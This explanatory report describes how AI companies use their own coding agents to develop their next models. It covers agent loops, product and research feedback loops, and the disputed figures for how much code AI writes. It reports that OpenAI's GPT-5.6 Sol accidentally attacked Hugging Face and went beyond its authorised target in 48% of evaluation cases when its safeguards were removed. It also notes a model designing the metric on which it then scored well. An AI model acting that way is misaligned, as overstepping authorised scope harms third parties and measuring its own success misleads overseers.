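# How AI developers use their own models to build the next ones

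## What does it mean for an AI developer to use its own models, and where is the loop?

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and then write prose or computer code on request. Programmers and researchers at the companies that build these models now use them in their own work, including building the next model. Software companies call it dogfooding when their staff use the company's own product at work, usually before customers get it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it "ant fooding", as Willison noted in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), the transcript of his public interview with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on the company's coding tool.

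For most software, dogfooding (the makers' use of their own product) only reveals faults. A company that sells accounting software, for example, can find bugs by keeping its own accounts in it. A language model that can program also does part of the work of building its next version. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of AI company staff, officials, academics and forecasters, found that the leading developers already use their best models, often before the public has access to them, to help build better ones. Some observers see this as the first stage of machines improving themselves, while others see a step like the one from machine code to modern programming languages.

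### What a coding agent does

The most important tool here is the coding agent, a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until a software task is done. A model alone can only return text, so it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and context and carries out its actions. Anthropic's coding agent is Claude Code, and OpenAI's is Codex. Some engineers say "agent" when they mean the harness, but Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* also separates the two, describing the agent as the repeating loop and the harness as the scaffold that manages it.

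Bolin (2026), of OpenAI, explains the mechanism in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, the folders the agent may change, and the user's request. It sends this to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model responds without requesting a tool, which may take hundreds of rounds. The prompt grows each round, and every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, so the harness must at some point replace the history with a shorter version.

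Take a task that comes up all the time in an AI company: a training job, the program that adjusts a model on data, keeps crashing and nobody knows why. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides an agent's work into gathering context, acting and verifying. Applied to the crash, that comes to roughly this:

1. The engineer describes the problem and gives the agent access to the machines.
2. The model requests commands that list the failing jobs and print their logs and settings. The harness runs them and returns the output.
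3. The model picks a possible cause and requests a test of it, such as a restart with one setting changed.
4. The job crashes again or it runs. Either result goes into the prompt, and the next test follows from it.
5. Once a change stops the crash, the agent brings the crash back on purpose, to check that it has found the cause, and then applies the fix. The engineer can interrupt at any point.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of the company's own use of Claude, describes a real case of this kind. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident, access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced them reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally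 have taken two to three days. Anthropic chose the example and made the estimate, and nobody had a person do the same task for comparison. The task also suits an agent unusually well, because every attempt gives a clear result.

A lasting fix usually has to go into the shared code. The engineer or the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that is reviewed before it is merged, or added to that code. Wu and Shihipar told Willison that Claude automatically reviews every pull request to Claude Code. A named human owner must also approve changes to the critical core of the product, but for the outer layers the automated review is increasingly the only one.

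### How much of model-building passes through code

Anthropic splits the making of a model into engineering, which means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training, and research, which means choosing experiments, interpreting what comes back and picking the next idea. Toner and colleagues make nearly the same cut by job title and list typical tasks for each:

- Research engineers write the code for an experiment, watch that it does not crash, fix bugs, find efficiency gains, build simulated environments and collect or generate data.
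- Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, rank competing ideas, divide up the computing power and design the tests that measure a model's abilities.

Everything on the engineers' list is either code or something that people do by running code. The same is true of much of the scientists' list. The design of an experiment ends up as a script and a settings file, and a researcher who wants to understand a strange result will normally write more code to slice the data and plot it. But scientists also have to choose which hypothesis deserves a week of computing power and judge whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, and those decisions don't reduce to code. The two jobs overlap in practice, and Toner and colleagues caution that little research exists on how AI developers divide their time. They also leave out of the core what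 a company needs before anyone can run an experiment, such as money, staff and hardware.

Models also contribute in ways that do not look like programming. Developers use them at very large scale to filter training data and to grade other models' answers, work that once needed human judgement. One company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made by hand. These environments are practice tasks on which a future model trains by trial and error.

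### The product loop and the research loop

An AI developer's use of its own models creates two loops, which people often speak of as one. In the product loop, staff find faults in the tool or the model as they use it, the company fixes them, and the tool becomes more useful to staff. In the research loop, a better model speeds up the research and engineering that produce the next model.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes both a product loop and a research loop around a single release. In the product loop, when odd failures began to affect users, engineers used Codex to find bugs in how the harness presented context to the model, and to work out why the system rarely reused earlier computation. In the research loop, the research team used Codex to monitor and debug the model's own training run, track patterns during training, and build applications that let researchers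 compare its behaviour with that of earlier models. The company described the model as "instrumental in creating itself", which overstates its examples, in which early versions helped people to debug, analyse and deploy later ones.

Either loop can run without the other. Bolin describes a bug in Codex's first support for outside tools, in which the harness listed the tools in an inconsistent order and the system had to redo work it could have reused. Fixing a bug like that makes the agent cheaper to run for everyone but doesn't change the model. A company that builds a harness around somebody else's model can run the product loop without ever training a model. Conversely, a model that filters training data helps produce its successor without using any employee's complaint about a product.

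The loops can also have different results. If a much better tool lets staff write code in half the time, but the next experiment is waiting for free computers or for someone to decide what it should be, the next model arrives no sooner. In *Research acceleration* (2026), its September account of agent use among its researchers, OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments because research has many possible bottlenecks.

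The two loops join where a fault found in use leads to a change in training. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said on the Latent Space podcast (*Claude Code*) that his team can place a new ability in the model itself, in the harness, or in a wider workflow that calls the tool. Only a change to the model carries over to the next model through training. Neither loop requires removing people. A system that designs and trains its own successor without people would be an example of what AI researchers call recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic says it has not reached that stage.

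### How a developer's own engineer differs from a customer

Anyone can buy Claude Code or Codex, but one advantage of working for the companies that make them is getting new models early. This can matter a good deal when a model is much better than the last. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, on the weeks when OpenAI had its Astra model and the public did not. He said this early access was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage and that some plans had moved forward by six months. He was praising his own product on social media and his claims have no measurement behind them, but it is plausible that early access helps. Anthropic also shows unreleased products to some early customers, so this advantage is not quite exclusive to staff.

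Staff also have closer contact with the people who can fix faults. A customer who hits a fault reports it and works around it, but Wu told Willison that her team instead changes the product so that it can handle the case. Anthropic gives new features to its employees first, and releases a feature only if enough of them start using it and keep using it. The product team also meets often with the people who train the models to discuss what the next generation should be able to do.

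Developers also have relevant expertise, which Toner and colleagues describe as a "dual advantage". People who build a model know its strengths and weaknesses, so they can tailor tasks to it and are well placed to notice when its output is wrong. The teams that develop and test models are also most familiar with the tasks of AI research, so they tend to shape new models towards those tasks without planning to.

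Finally, cost hardly limits how much employees use the models. Soon after Claude Code's release, Cherny and Wu told Latent Space that employees used it for free and that a few ran up thousands of dollars a day by automating large jobs, when the average active user was spending about $6. The highest bills have since grown. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports coding-agent bills of up to $23,000 a day among OpenAI's researchers. Readers of productivity figures from inside AI companies should keep these conditions in mind, because customers using the same product have few of them.

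### From copied snippets to agents that work for hours

Until 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote code much as people did at other technology companies. Then chatbots arrived, and through 2024 they usually asked a chatbot for a short piece of code and pasted the answer into a text editor.

Claude Code grew out of an experiment. Cherny joined Anthropic at the end of 2024. According to Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026), his team looked for products that could generate the signals needed to improve the models. Within a month he had a prototype that ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. At first he used it for things like commenting on the music he was playing. He told Latent Space that it became useful once he let it run commands and write code. His immediate colleagues started using it, then the company opened it to all its engineers and researchers, and the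 chart of daily internal users went nearly straight up for days. In Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), Cherny recalls that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, asked him whether he was forcing engineers to use it.

Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025 as a limited preview. The announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, called the tool already "indispensable" to the company's own team and said the goal was to learn how developers use Claude for coding, so that Anthropic could improve later models. The product loop was therefore part of the tool's stated purpose from its public release. OpenAI released the terminal version of Codex that April.

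Wu remembers closely reading every permission request from these early agents and refusing many of them. By July 2026 she could often hand over a whole feature in a single request. Anthropic also cites measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, of the longest software tasks its models could complete about half the time. These grew from tasks that take a person four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that the agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

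The leading AI companies routinely use their own models to build the next ones, but the extent and effects of this practice are harder to establish. Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026 covers one kind of output at one company. It doesn't show how much of the whole job these developers have handed over, how much faster their people work as a result, or whether better models arrive sooner. If the loop does speed things up, it is also unclear whether it does so on all tasks or mainly on those that AI developers perform themselves.

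## How does use inside the company improve the tool and the next model?

Coding agents have trouble with long sessions, in which the harness has to replace the history with a summary that the model writes. OpenAI calls this compaction. During 2025 many Codex users complained that the agent forgot much of its earlier work, and OpenAI tried several kinds of fixes over the following year.

In October 2025, after weeks of public reports that Codex had got worse, OpenAI put some of its best engineers on the problem full-time. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, published the findings under his nickname in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). A growing share of sessions used compaction, which summarizes the earlier conversation, and tests showed that the agent did worse with each compaction in a session. In about a week, the team changed the harness to avoid summarizing summaries and added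 a warning advising people to keep conversations short.

It is hard to write a general rule for what a summary should keep, so OpenAI also addressed the problem in training. Early in 2026 Sottiaux told the podcast Dev Interrupted that the company had trained the model on the whole process, and that complaints had almost stopped. The agent could now fill the model's context window about 20 times without losing track of its work. In September OpenAI changed the harness again, so that Codex let the model keep notes and search its earlier text. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for that model, explains that a summary can leave out why an earlier fix failed.

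The complaints that set off the October investigation came from the public. OpenAI's own staff used Codex too, but the team had seen no immediate evidence of a problem in the staff's usage.

### Where the fix goes

A company that makes only a harness has to work around whatever the model does badly. OpenAI and Anthropic can also change the model. Sottiaux told Dev Interrupted that his team sometimes decides not to fix a problem in the harness because it expects training to solve it in three to six months.

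The quickest fix is to change the instructions a team writes for its own agent. Claude Code reads a file called Claude.md, where a team describes its codebase and working practices. According to Anthropic's *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, the company's data infrastructure team ends each task by asking Claude to summarise the session and suggest improvements to this file, so the next session can start with better instructions. This only helps people who use the same file, and it doesn't change the model.

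If a fault affects everyone, the developer can change the harness or the system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every task. These changes can remain in place after they stop being useful. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison that the system prompt used to tell Claude always to verify changes to a user interface. Claude then ran needless tests even when someone only wanted a few words replaced, so the team softened the wording. The team has cut the system prompt by 80% for its newest models, partly by removing examples and prohibitions that had started to limit them. Older models still get the full version.

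Some faults need a quick fix in the harness and a slower one in future models. Codex edits a file by sending a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. When a patch failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and rewrote it, and an interruption between those two steps could lose the file. Tibo planned to change the harness within the coming week to limit the riskiest sequences of edits, and to improve future models so that they stopped deleting and rewriting files when a patch failed.

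A later change to the prompt or the model can bring an old fault back, so the teams also turn faults into tests. Regression tests, which recreate a past failure and check that it stays fixed, work well for ordinary bugs that either occur or don't. Because a model's behaviour varies from one run to the next, developers also need evaluations, which score it over many tasks. When a code change causes an incident, the Claude Code team adds it to a set of changes that every later version of its automated code reviewer must handle. The team also builds evaluations for habits that annoy people, such as Claude telling users to go to sleep, or stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether it should continue.

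OpenAI used the same method after a much more serious failure, an accidental cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It built an evaluation to test whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model from July 2026, did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. An evaluation like this can show that a new model no longer misbehaves in this way, but not which part of its training fixed the problem.

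In spring 2026, Anthropic traced a month of complaints about Claude Code to three of its own changes. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates when Anthropic released and fixed each change, which are the best evidence of how long fixes take.

| Fault | Fix | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: an instruction to keep replies short made the code worse | Anthropic removed the instruction | 4 days after release |
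| Claude Code: a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Anthropic corrected the software | 15 days after release |
| Claude Code: the model thought for less time by default | Anthropic restored the higher setting | 34 days after release |
| Codex: the model deleted and recreated files | OpenAI planned limits in the harness | About a week after the findings |
| Codex: faults left for a new model | OpenAI trains a new model | Three to six months |

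Writing the correction probably took little of the time. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the reasoning bug, because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The 34 days went mostly to a disagreement about what users wanted. Anthropic had lowered the setting because long waits made the program look frozen, and it first responded to complaints by making the setting easier to see. Most users still didn't change it, and Anthropic reversed its decision after more of them complained.

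### How the Claude Code team releases software

The Claude Code team tries nearly everything on its colleagues first. *How Claude Code is built* (Orosz, 2025) reported that about a dozen engineers put out roughly 60 to 100 internal releases a day in 2025. Each change produced a new version of the program, and everyone at Anthropic used the internal version. Public releases were less frequent, though still frequent for commercial software. Adam Wolff, an engineer on the team, said in a conference talk that the team tried to make one every weekday (Wolff, *Engineering at AI Speed*).

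The team does little long-range planning. Fiona Fung, its director of engineering, recalls in Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) that a six-month plan the team once wrote was out of date by the third month. The team now builds a prototype, gets many colleagues to use it and acts on their feedback. Everyone on the team, including non-engineers, has to use Claude Code. Fung used to read the customer feedback channels each morning, but Claude now summarises them automatically.

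Employees post complaints in channels on Slack, the company's chat system. A version of Claude that works inside Slack can watch such a channel and respond to each bug report before any engineer reads it, by writing a fix and alerting the engineer who last changed that part of the code.

Wolff describes one change to Claude Code that colleagues objected to almost at once. Claude Code runs its commands through a shell, the program that interprets what people type in a terminal. At first it kept one shell open and ran commands one after another, which was slow. Wolff changed it to start a new shell for every command, so that many could run at the same time, and released the change internally. But the new shells lacked the shortcuts and settings that programmers build up over years, and without them Claude often couldn't work with their projects. After about a day of complaints, Wolff kept the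 faster design but spent three weeks trying out ways to copy people's settings into each new shell, with his colleagues as the test users.

Every engineer knows how many employees must adopt a new feature and keep using it before the company releases it to the public. Wu told Willison that an unpolished feature fails this test because people stop using it. A feature can pass even if its managers don't see the point of it. Wu didn't understand why anyone would want to control a session on their laptop from their phone until she learned that people were plugging in their laptops at night, locking the screens and carrying on from the couch.

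Developers test riskier features internally for longer before releasing them. Anthropic's staff began using auto mode in January 2026, and the company released it to the public on March 24. In this mode, a second model checks each action that would otherwise need the user's permission. The team used those months to build evaluations. It also hired outside testers to attack the feature, because use by well-meaning colleagues would rarely show how it behaves under attack.

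Continued use is a sensible test of whether people like a feature. It is much weaker evidence that the feature improves their work.

### What early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex did for later ones

OpenAI's February 2026 launch post for GPT-5.3-Codex gives the fullest account of a model being used on its own successor versions. Engineers found two harness faults with Codex's help, and these faults show how a good model can look bad.

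One fault was in context rendering, the step in which the harness assembles the prompt. If the harness drops or garbles something, the model works from the wrong information and looks stupid to the user. The other fault was a low cache hit rate. A server can save its computation for the opening part of a prompt and reuse it when the next prompt begins the same way. If the openings rarely match, the server repeats the work, which makes responses slower and more expensive. Neither fault requires training to fix, but a team that blamed the model could waste months retraining it.

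Codex also analysed the quality of the model's interactions with people during training and proposed fixes. After the launch, Codex added and removed computers as demand changed.

OpenAI describes a researcher who wanted to know how much more GPT-5.3-Codex got done per turn, meaning between one user message and the next. The model came up with several simple text-matching rules to estimate how often the agent asked for clarification, how often users reacted well or badly, and how far the task had progressed. It then ran the rules over all the session logs and wrote a report. People seemed happier with the new model, which made more progress per turn and asked fewer questions.

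OpenAI said the model asked fewer questions because it understood people's intentions better. That may be right, but a model that guessed instead of asking would also ask fewer questions. A text-matching rule can count a "thanks" or a "no, that's wrong", but it misses users who give up without saying anything. The model had also designed the measure on which it did better. The method was probably good enough for a quick look during testing, and without the model's help the researcher would have had to write the rules by hand.

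Other data from the tests looked so odd that OpenAI's standard charts were of little use. A data scientist used the model to build new ones, and the model then summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes.

OpenAI uses Codex to manage releases, debug and deal with test results. These tasks are ordinary, but at OpenAI they help to produce a better version of Codex itself. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called some headlines' claim that Codex had built itself an overstatement, since other software companies also use such tools for these tasks.

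OpenAI has said similar things about some later models:

- GPT-5.5, from April 2026, studied weeks of customer traffic through Codex and wrote new rules for sharing the work among OpenAI's chips. The newsletter issue *I would say, like, I think the last two years have been surprisingly slow* relays OpenAI's figure that this made the model produce text more than 20% faster.
- GPT-5.6 Sol continued this work. It tested new ways of routing requests and helped to speed up the basic computation by which the model predicts text. OpenAI wrote that the improvements in sharing out the work alone had "dramatically" cut the cost of running its models.
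- Sol also ran the post-training of Luna, a smaller model in the same family. Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves. As The Decoder reported, a researcher gave Sol a loosely worded request to find the right settings, choose the chips, start the training script and check that it was running properly. Kathy Shi, a researcher at OpenAI, said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this.

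Running a model faster makes the tool more pleasant to use, though not more capable. It probably also helps training, because a model that learns by trial and error has to produce a huge number of attempts. The post-training of Luna is closer to a model making another model, but a person asked for it, and Sol had an existing script to launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

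The launch post for GPT-6 Astra, published two months later, doesn't describe the model working on its own development. But outsiders with early access used it for similar work, and Latent Space found that it could help people choose and train models, label data and read logs.

### How a session log becomes a success rate

A coding agent's log contains the user's requests, the model's replies, the commands it ran and their output. Nobody could read all the logs at a large company, but a second model can read each one and answer a fixed set of questions about it. Analysts then add up the answers by month, model or type of task.

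Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of its staff's most open-ended Claude Code sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months (from about 26%). In these sessions, the task had no clear specification and the engineer didn't know what the answer would look like. Anthropic gives separate rates for trivial, routine and substantial tasks. Another copy of Claude judges each session, counting it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked and needed no corrections.

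An engineer's corrections are a useful signal because they come from somebody who knows the job. The judge has only the log to go on, however, and can miss several things:

- If Claude writes code with a hidden flaw, and the engineer accepts it and moves on, the session looks like a success. The flaw may crash something three weeks later.
- An engineer who is tired of explaining may finish the job by hand. The log then contains no correction, although a strict judge might notice that the work was incomplete.
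- The judge may fail to see the same mistakes as the model it is judging. When Anthropic investigated the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, it showed the faulty change to two of its models. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the slightly older Opus 4.6 did not, even with all the relevant code in front of it.
- The mix of tasks changes. Staff who have learned what Claude is good at may hand over more suitable problems, which would raise the rate. They may also become bolder and hand over harder ones, which would lower it.

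Anthropic warns that changing workloads can move the rate in the short term. It doesn't report how often engineers agreed with the judge about their own sessions, though it did check for bias in a different exercise, which used researchers' sessions to test how well Claude picks the next step in an investigation. Even so, the judge's errors are unlikely to account for most of a 50-point rise unless they also changed a great deal in six months. The rate is good evidence that staff have to correct Claude much less often than they did. It doesn't measure whether the code is right, but data on how much of it staff later had to repair would help show that.

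Anthropic also applies this technique to its users' sessions. In one analysis, a model sorted the decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. Anthropic found that people made, on average, about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

Developers can also use logs to test a model before its release. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed the identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last reply. Software then labelled the new replies. This tests the model on real requests, though these change over time and OpenAI can't fully recreate the original circumstances. Coding sessions should be especially hard to replay. Once the new model runs a different command, the rest of the old log no longer applies, so the tester needs a working copy of the files and tools as they were at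 that moment.

### Do the companies train on their employees' sessions?

OpenAI and Anthropic may well also train new models on their employees' sessions, but neither company says so in these accounts.

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe using logs of real work to measure their models, and both train later models to behave better in ways users have asked for. OpenAI has an internal evaluation suite based on real AI research work, on which Sol scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.5. Anthropic trains Claude to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Neither company explains how a problem in someone's session gets into the training of a model.

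Use inside the company could improve the next model in at least three ways. Engineers could notice a recurring failure and write new practice tasks that resemble it, without using anyone's logs. They could train the model to imitate successful sessions. Or they could use people's reactions as a score, so that the model learns to avoid whatever made users correct it. OpenAI's work on compaction would fit any of these.

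Public evidence does not settle whether companies train new models on staff sessions, but there are good reasons to suspect that these sessions play some part. They contain hard problems and expert corrections, and a company needs no customer's permission to use them. When Boris Cherny built Claude Code, his group at Anthropic was looking for products that would generate signals for improving the models. But staff sessions are also full of unreleased research and internal code, which a public model might later reproduce. Practice tasks written from scratch avoid that risk. They can also be run thousands of times and checked automatically, whereas a log records a single attempt.

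### The danger of tuning a tool to its makers

AI company staff have expertise, free access and help from the tool's designers that few customers can match. If they are also the tool's main testers, it can get better for them while getting worse for everyone else.

In spring 2026, Anthropic failed to catch two problems through internal use and testing. Many employees were using a different build from the public one so they could test new features. The reasoning bug was also hard to reproduce, partly because of an unrelated experiment that ran only inside the company. A separate change to how the program displays the model's reasoning hid the bug in most terminal sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public build. The instruction to keep replies short showed no sign of trouble during several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations,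 one of them showed a 3% drop in performance.

Outside the company, a user, Stella Laurenzo, had collected much better evidence of the decline. She analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before acting to editing files straight away. InfoQ (2026) noted that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report but that the symptoms match closely. The reasoning bug probably also made customers reach their usage limits sooner, which an employee with no limit would have had little reason to notice.

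Differences between computers caused an earlier failure. Wolff wanted to store users' conversations in SQLite, a popular database program that needed a component built for each type of computer. Many customers' machines lacked the component, so Claude Code crashed at startup. Many complaints came in within a week, and Wolff removed the feature after about two weeks. He said that the problem was hard to judge from the company's own computers, and that Anthropic's strict security made it difficult even to set up a Windows machine for testing. Similarly, the team learned only from international users, two months after the public release, that the cursor went to the wrong place in text with double-width characters.

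Experts' habits can also make a useful feature look unnecessary. Claude Code has a dedicated tool for editing files, which lets the program show each change and ask for approval. Most of Anthropic's staff use auto mode and rarely look at these requests, and Wu told Willison that for people like them the team could probably remove the tool and be "totally fine". The team has kept it because newcomers like it. The team knew its own preferences were misleading here, but usage figures from inside the company would have supported removing the tool.

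Training can build the maker's habits into the model, where they are harder to remove. OpenAI trained its Codex models to strongly prefer certain tools, including one of two common search programs. According to Latent Space, other companies that build on these models have found that the models work better when tools have familiar names, and some have renamed their own tools to match. Sottiaux defends the close fit between model and harness by arguing that a system built for one setting will outperform one built for every setting. He is probably right about performance in Codex, but the close fit makes extra work for everyone who uses the model elsewhere.

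OpenAI responded to its quality problems in October 2025 by putting all its employees on the public setup until it had finished its investigation. Anthropic responded to its own in April 2026 by promising that more of its staff would use the exact public build. Neither company could sensibly keep all its staff on the public version permanently, because some of them have to try new features before customers get them.

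## How much of their own work do AI developers give to their models?

Almost everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic now uses the company's own models, and the models write most of the code. It is hard to be more exact because each developer counts something different.

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it, as Kanchwala reported in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026). The share had been 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still cited the April figure in late October.

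OpenAI's figure is less certain because it may not refer to OpenAI's own code. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an investors' conference in spring 2026 that during December coding agents went from writing 20% of "your code" to writing 80% of it, as quoted in JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%*. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* reported this as a figure for OpenAI, but he may have meant programmers' code in general. The company has firmer data on its staff, 98% of whom use Codex, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*.

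The figures for Microsoft and Meta come from a conversation between their chief executives at a Meta event in April 2025. Satya Nadella said that software had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories. Mark Zuckerberg had no current number for Meta, but guessed that AI would do about half of the company's development within a year. Both figures are too old to compare with the others.

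| Company | Date | Number | What it counts | Out of what | Who said it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% | Lines attributed to Claude | Lines merged into production code | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, one team | July 2026 | 65% | Pull requests landed by an internal agent | The product engineering team's pull requests | Cat Wu, to Willison |
| OpenAI | Spring 2026 | About 80% | Code written by coding agents | "Your code" | Greg Brockman |
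| OpenAI | June 2026 | 98% | Staff who use Codex | All staff | OpenAI, reported by Constantin |
| OpenAI, research staff | August 2026 | 3.1 | Workdays of agent running time | Each workday of human labour | OpenAI |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | AI-generated code that engineers approved | New code | Sundar Pichai |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20% to 30% | Code "written by software" | Code in its repositories | Satya Nadella |
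| Meta | April 2025 | About half (a forecast for the next year) | Development done by AI | All development | Mark Zuckerberg |

### One team's week, counted five ways

In an ordinary week, all five engineers on a hypothetical team use a coding agent at least once, though one only asks it a question. Together they work on 40 tasks, including design meetings and calls with customers, and the agent contributes to 18. The team's repository receives 20 pull requests. The agent opens 6 by itself in response to bug reports, and the engineers open the other 14, often with code the agent wrote.

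The team produces 10,000 lines of new code that week. The agent writes 9,000, the engineers type 600, and an ordinary program with no AI generates the remaining 400. The team throws away 6,000 of these lines, which were scripts and failed experiments, and merges the other 4,000. The agent wrote 3,200 of the merged lines. But one engineer has switched off the label that marks the agent's work, so 800 of those lines are unlabeled and the records show only 2,400 as the agent's.

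| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who use the agent | 5 of 5 engineers | 100% |
| Work that involves the agent | 18 of 40 tasks | 45% |
| Pull requests the agent opens | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| New code the agent generates | 9,000 of 10,000 lines | 90% |
| Merged lines attributed to the agent | 2,400 of 4,000 lines | 60% |

The team's manager could quote any of these percentages truthfully.

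The share of staff who use a tool stops being informative once it nears 100%. More than 92% of OpenAI's technical staff already used Codex by December 2025, but the way they used it changed greatly over the following months. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and outside academics, found that the median researcher at the company generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the small pieces of text that models write) in June 2026 as in November 2025.

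The share of work that involves AI depends on what counts as involvement. In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff said they used Claude in about 60% of their work. At OpenAI, Codex reviews every internal pull request, so if review counts as involvement, the share of pull requests involving AI is 100%, even if people wrote every line.

A count of pull requests gives a one-line correction the same weight as a new feature. It also matters whether the count covers requests opened or requests merged, because agents can open many requests that nobody accepts. GitHub, the largest host of shared code, counts requests opened. Agents opened more than 40% of the pull requests on its platform in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

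The method of averaging can change the result. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the average employee produces more than 85% of their output tokens with Codex and the rest with ChatGPT. The share for the company as a whole is 99.8%, because the heaviest users of Codex produce far more text than anyone else. The average among engineers is 99%. These percentages compare two of OpenAI's products, so they don't mean that AI does 99% of an engineer's work.

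All five measures also miss much of what an AI company's staff do. If an engineer spends three days deciding what to build and ten minutes asking an agent to build it, the code figures can make that work look almost fully automated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single measure is good enough and recommends that companies also track how researchers divide their time, where AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how spending splits between people and machines.

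OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays is a step towards measuring time: in mid-August 2026, agents across the research organisation ran for about 25 hours for every eight hours that people worked. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. But an agent can run for hours on an approach that fails, and several agents can try the same problem at once, so an hour of running time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work.

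### Anthropic's 80% and 90%

Anthropic defines its figure more clearly than the other companies do. In May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged into Anthropic's production code, the code that runs its products and systems. Before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. However, Anthropic's leaders have publicly said that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code.

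The company explains in a footnote that the leaders' estimates are higher because they include scripts and experimental code, much of which never reaches production. People often leave such code entirely to an agent, since it only has to work once. In the invented week, the agent wrote 90% of all the new code but only 80% of the code the team merged.

Two features of the stricter measure lower it further. The system that credits lines to Claude misses some of its work and counts it as somebody else's. The total also includes lines that ordinary software generated automatically, which reduces Claude's percentage. If the invented team left out its 400 automatic lines, the agent's true share of merged code would rise from 80% to 89%. Anthropic doesn't give the size of either effect, but together they could plausibly account for the difference.

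The typical engineer at Anthropic now merges about eight times as much code as in 2024, so a fifth of the new total would be more than the entire 2024 total. A human share of a tenth or a fifth therefore doesn't mean that people there write only a tenth or a fifth as much code as they used to.

Cat Wu told Willison in July 2026 that Claude Tag, the version of Claude that works inside Slack, "lands" 65% of product engineering pull requests. She said the figure covered only her team, not all of Anthropic. The team still uses Claude Code for its most complex tasks, so people did not necessarily write the other 35% by hand.

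This helps to reconcile the 65% with Boris Cherny's claim that Claude Code was "100% written by Claude Code". He made the claim at a business conference in June, as Lichtenberg reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code* (2026). Both figures can be true if Claude Tag handles most of the requests and engineers direct Claude Code through the rest. Cherny also said that another copy of Claude, not a person, now gives the instructions in most Claude Code sessions.

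Claims of 100% usually concern one person or one product. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported such claims from individual engineers at the start of the year. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes an internal product that a team of three, later seven, built with Codex from an empty repository. After five months it had about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests. Reaching 100% is easiest in a new project, because the agent doesn't have to fit its work into years of older code with undocumented quirks.

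### Amodei's forecast

In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (by September 2025) and essentially all of it in twelve (by March 2026).

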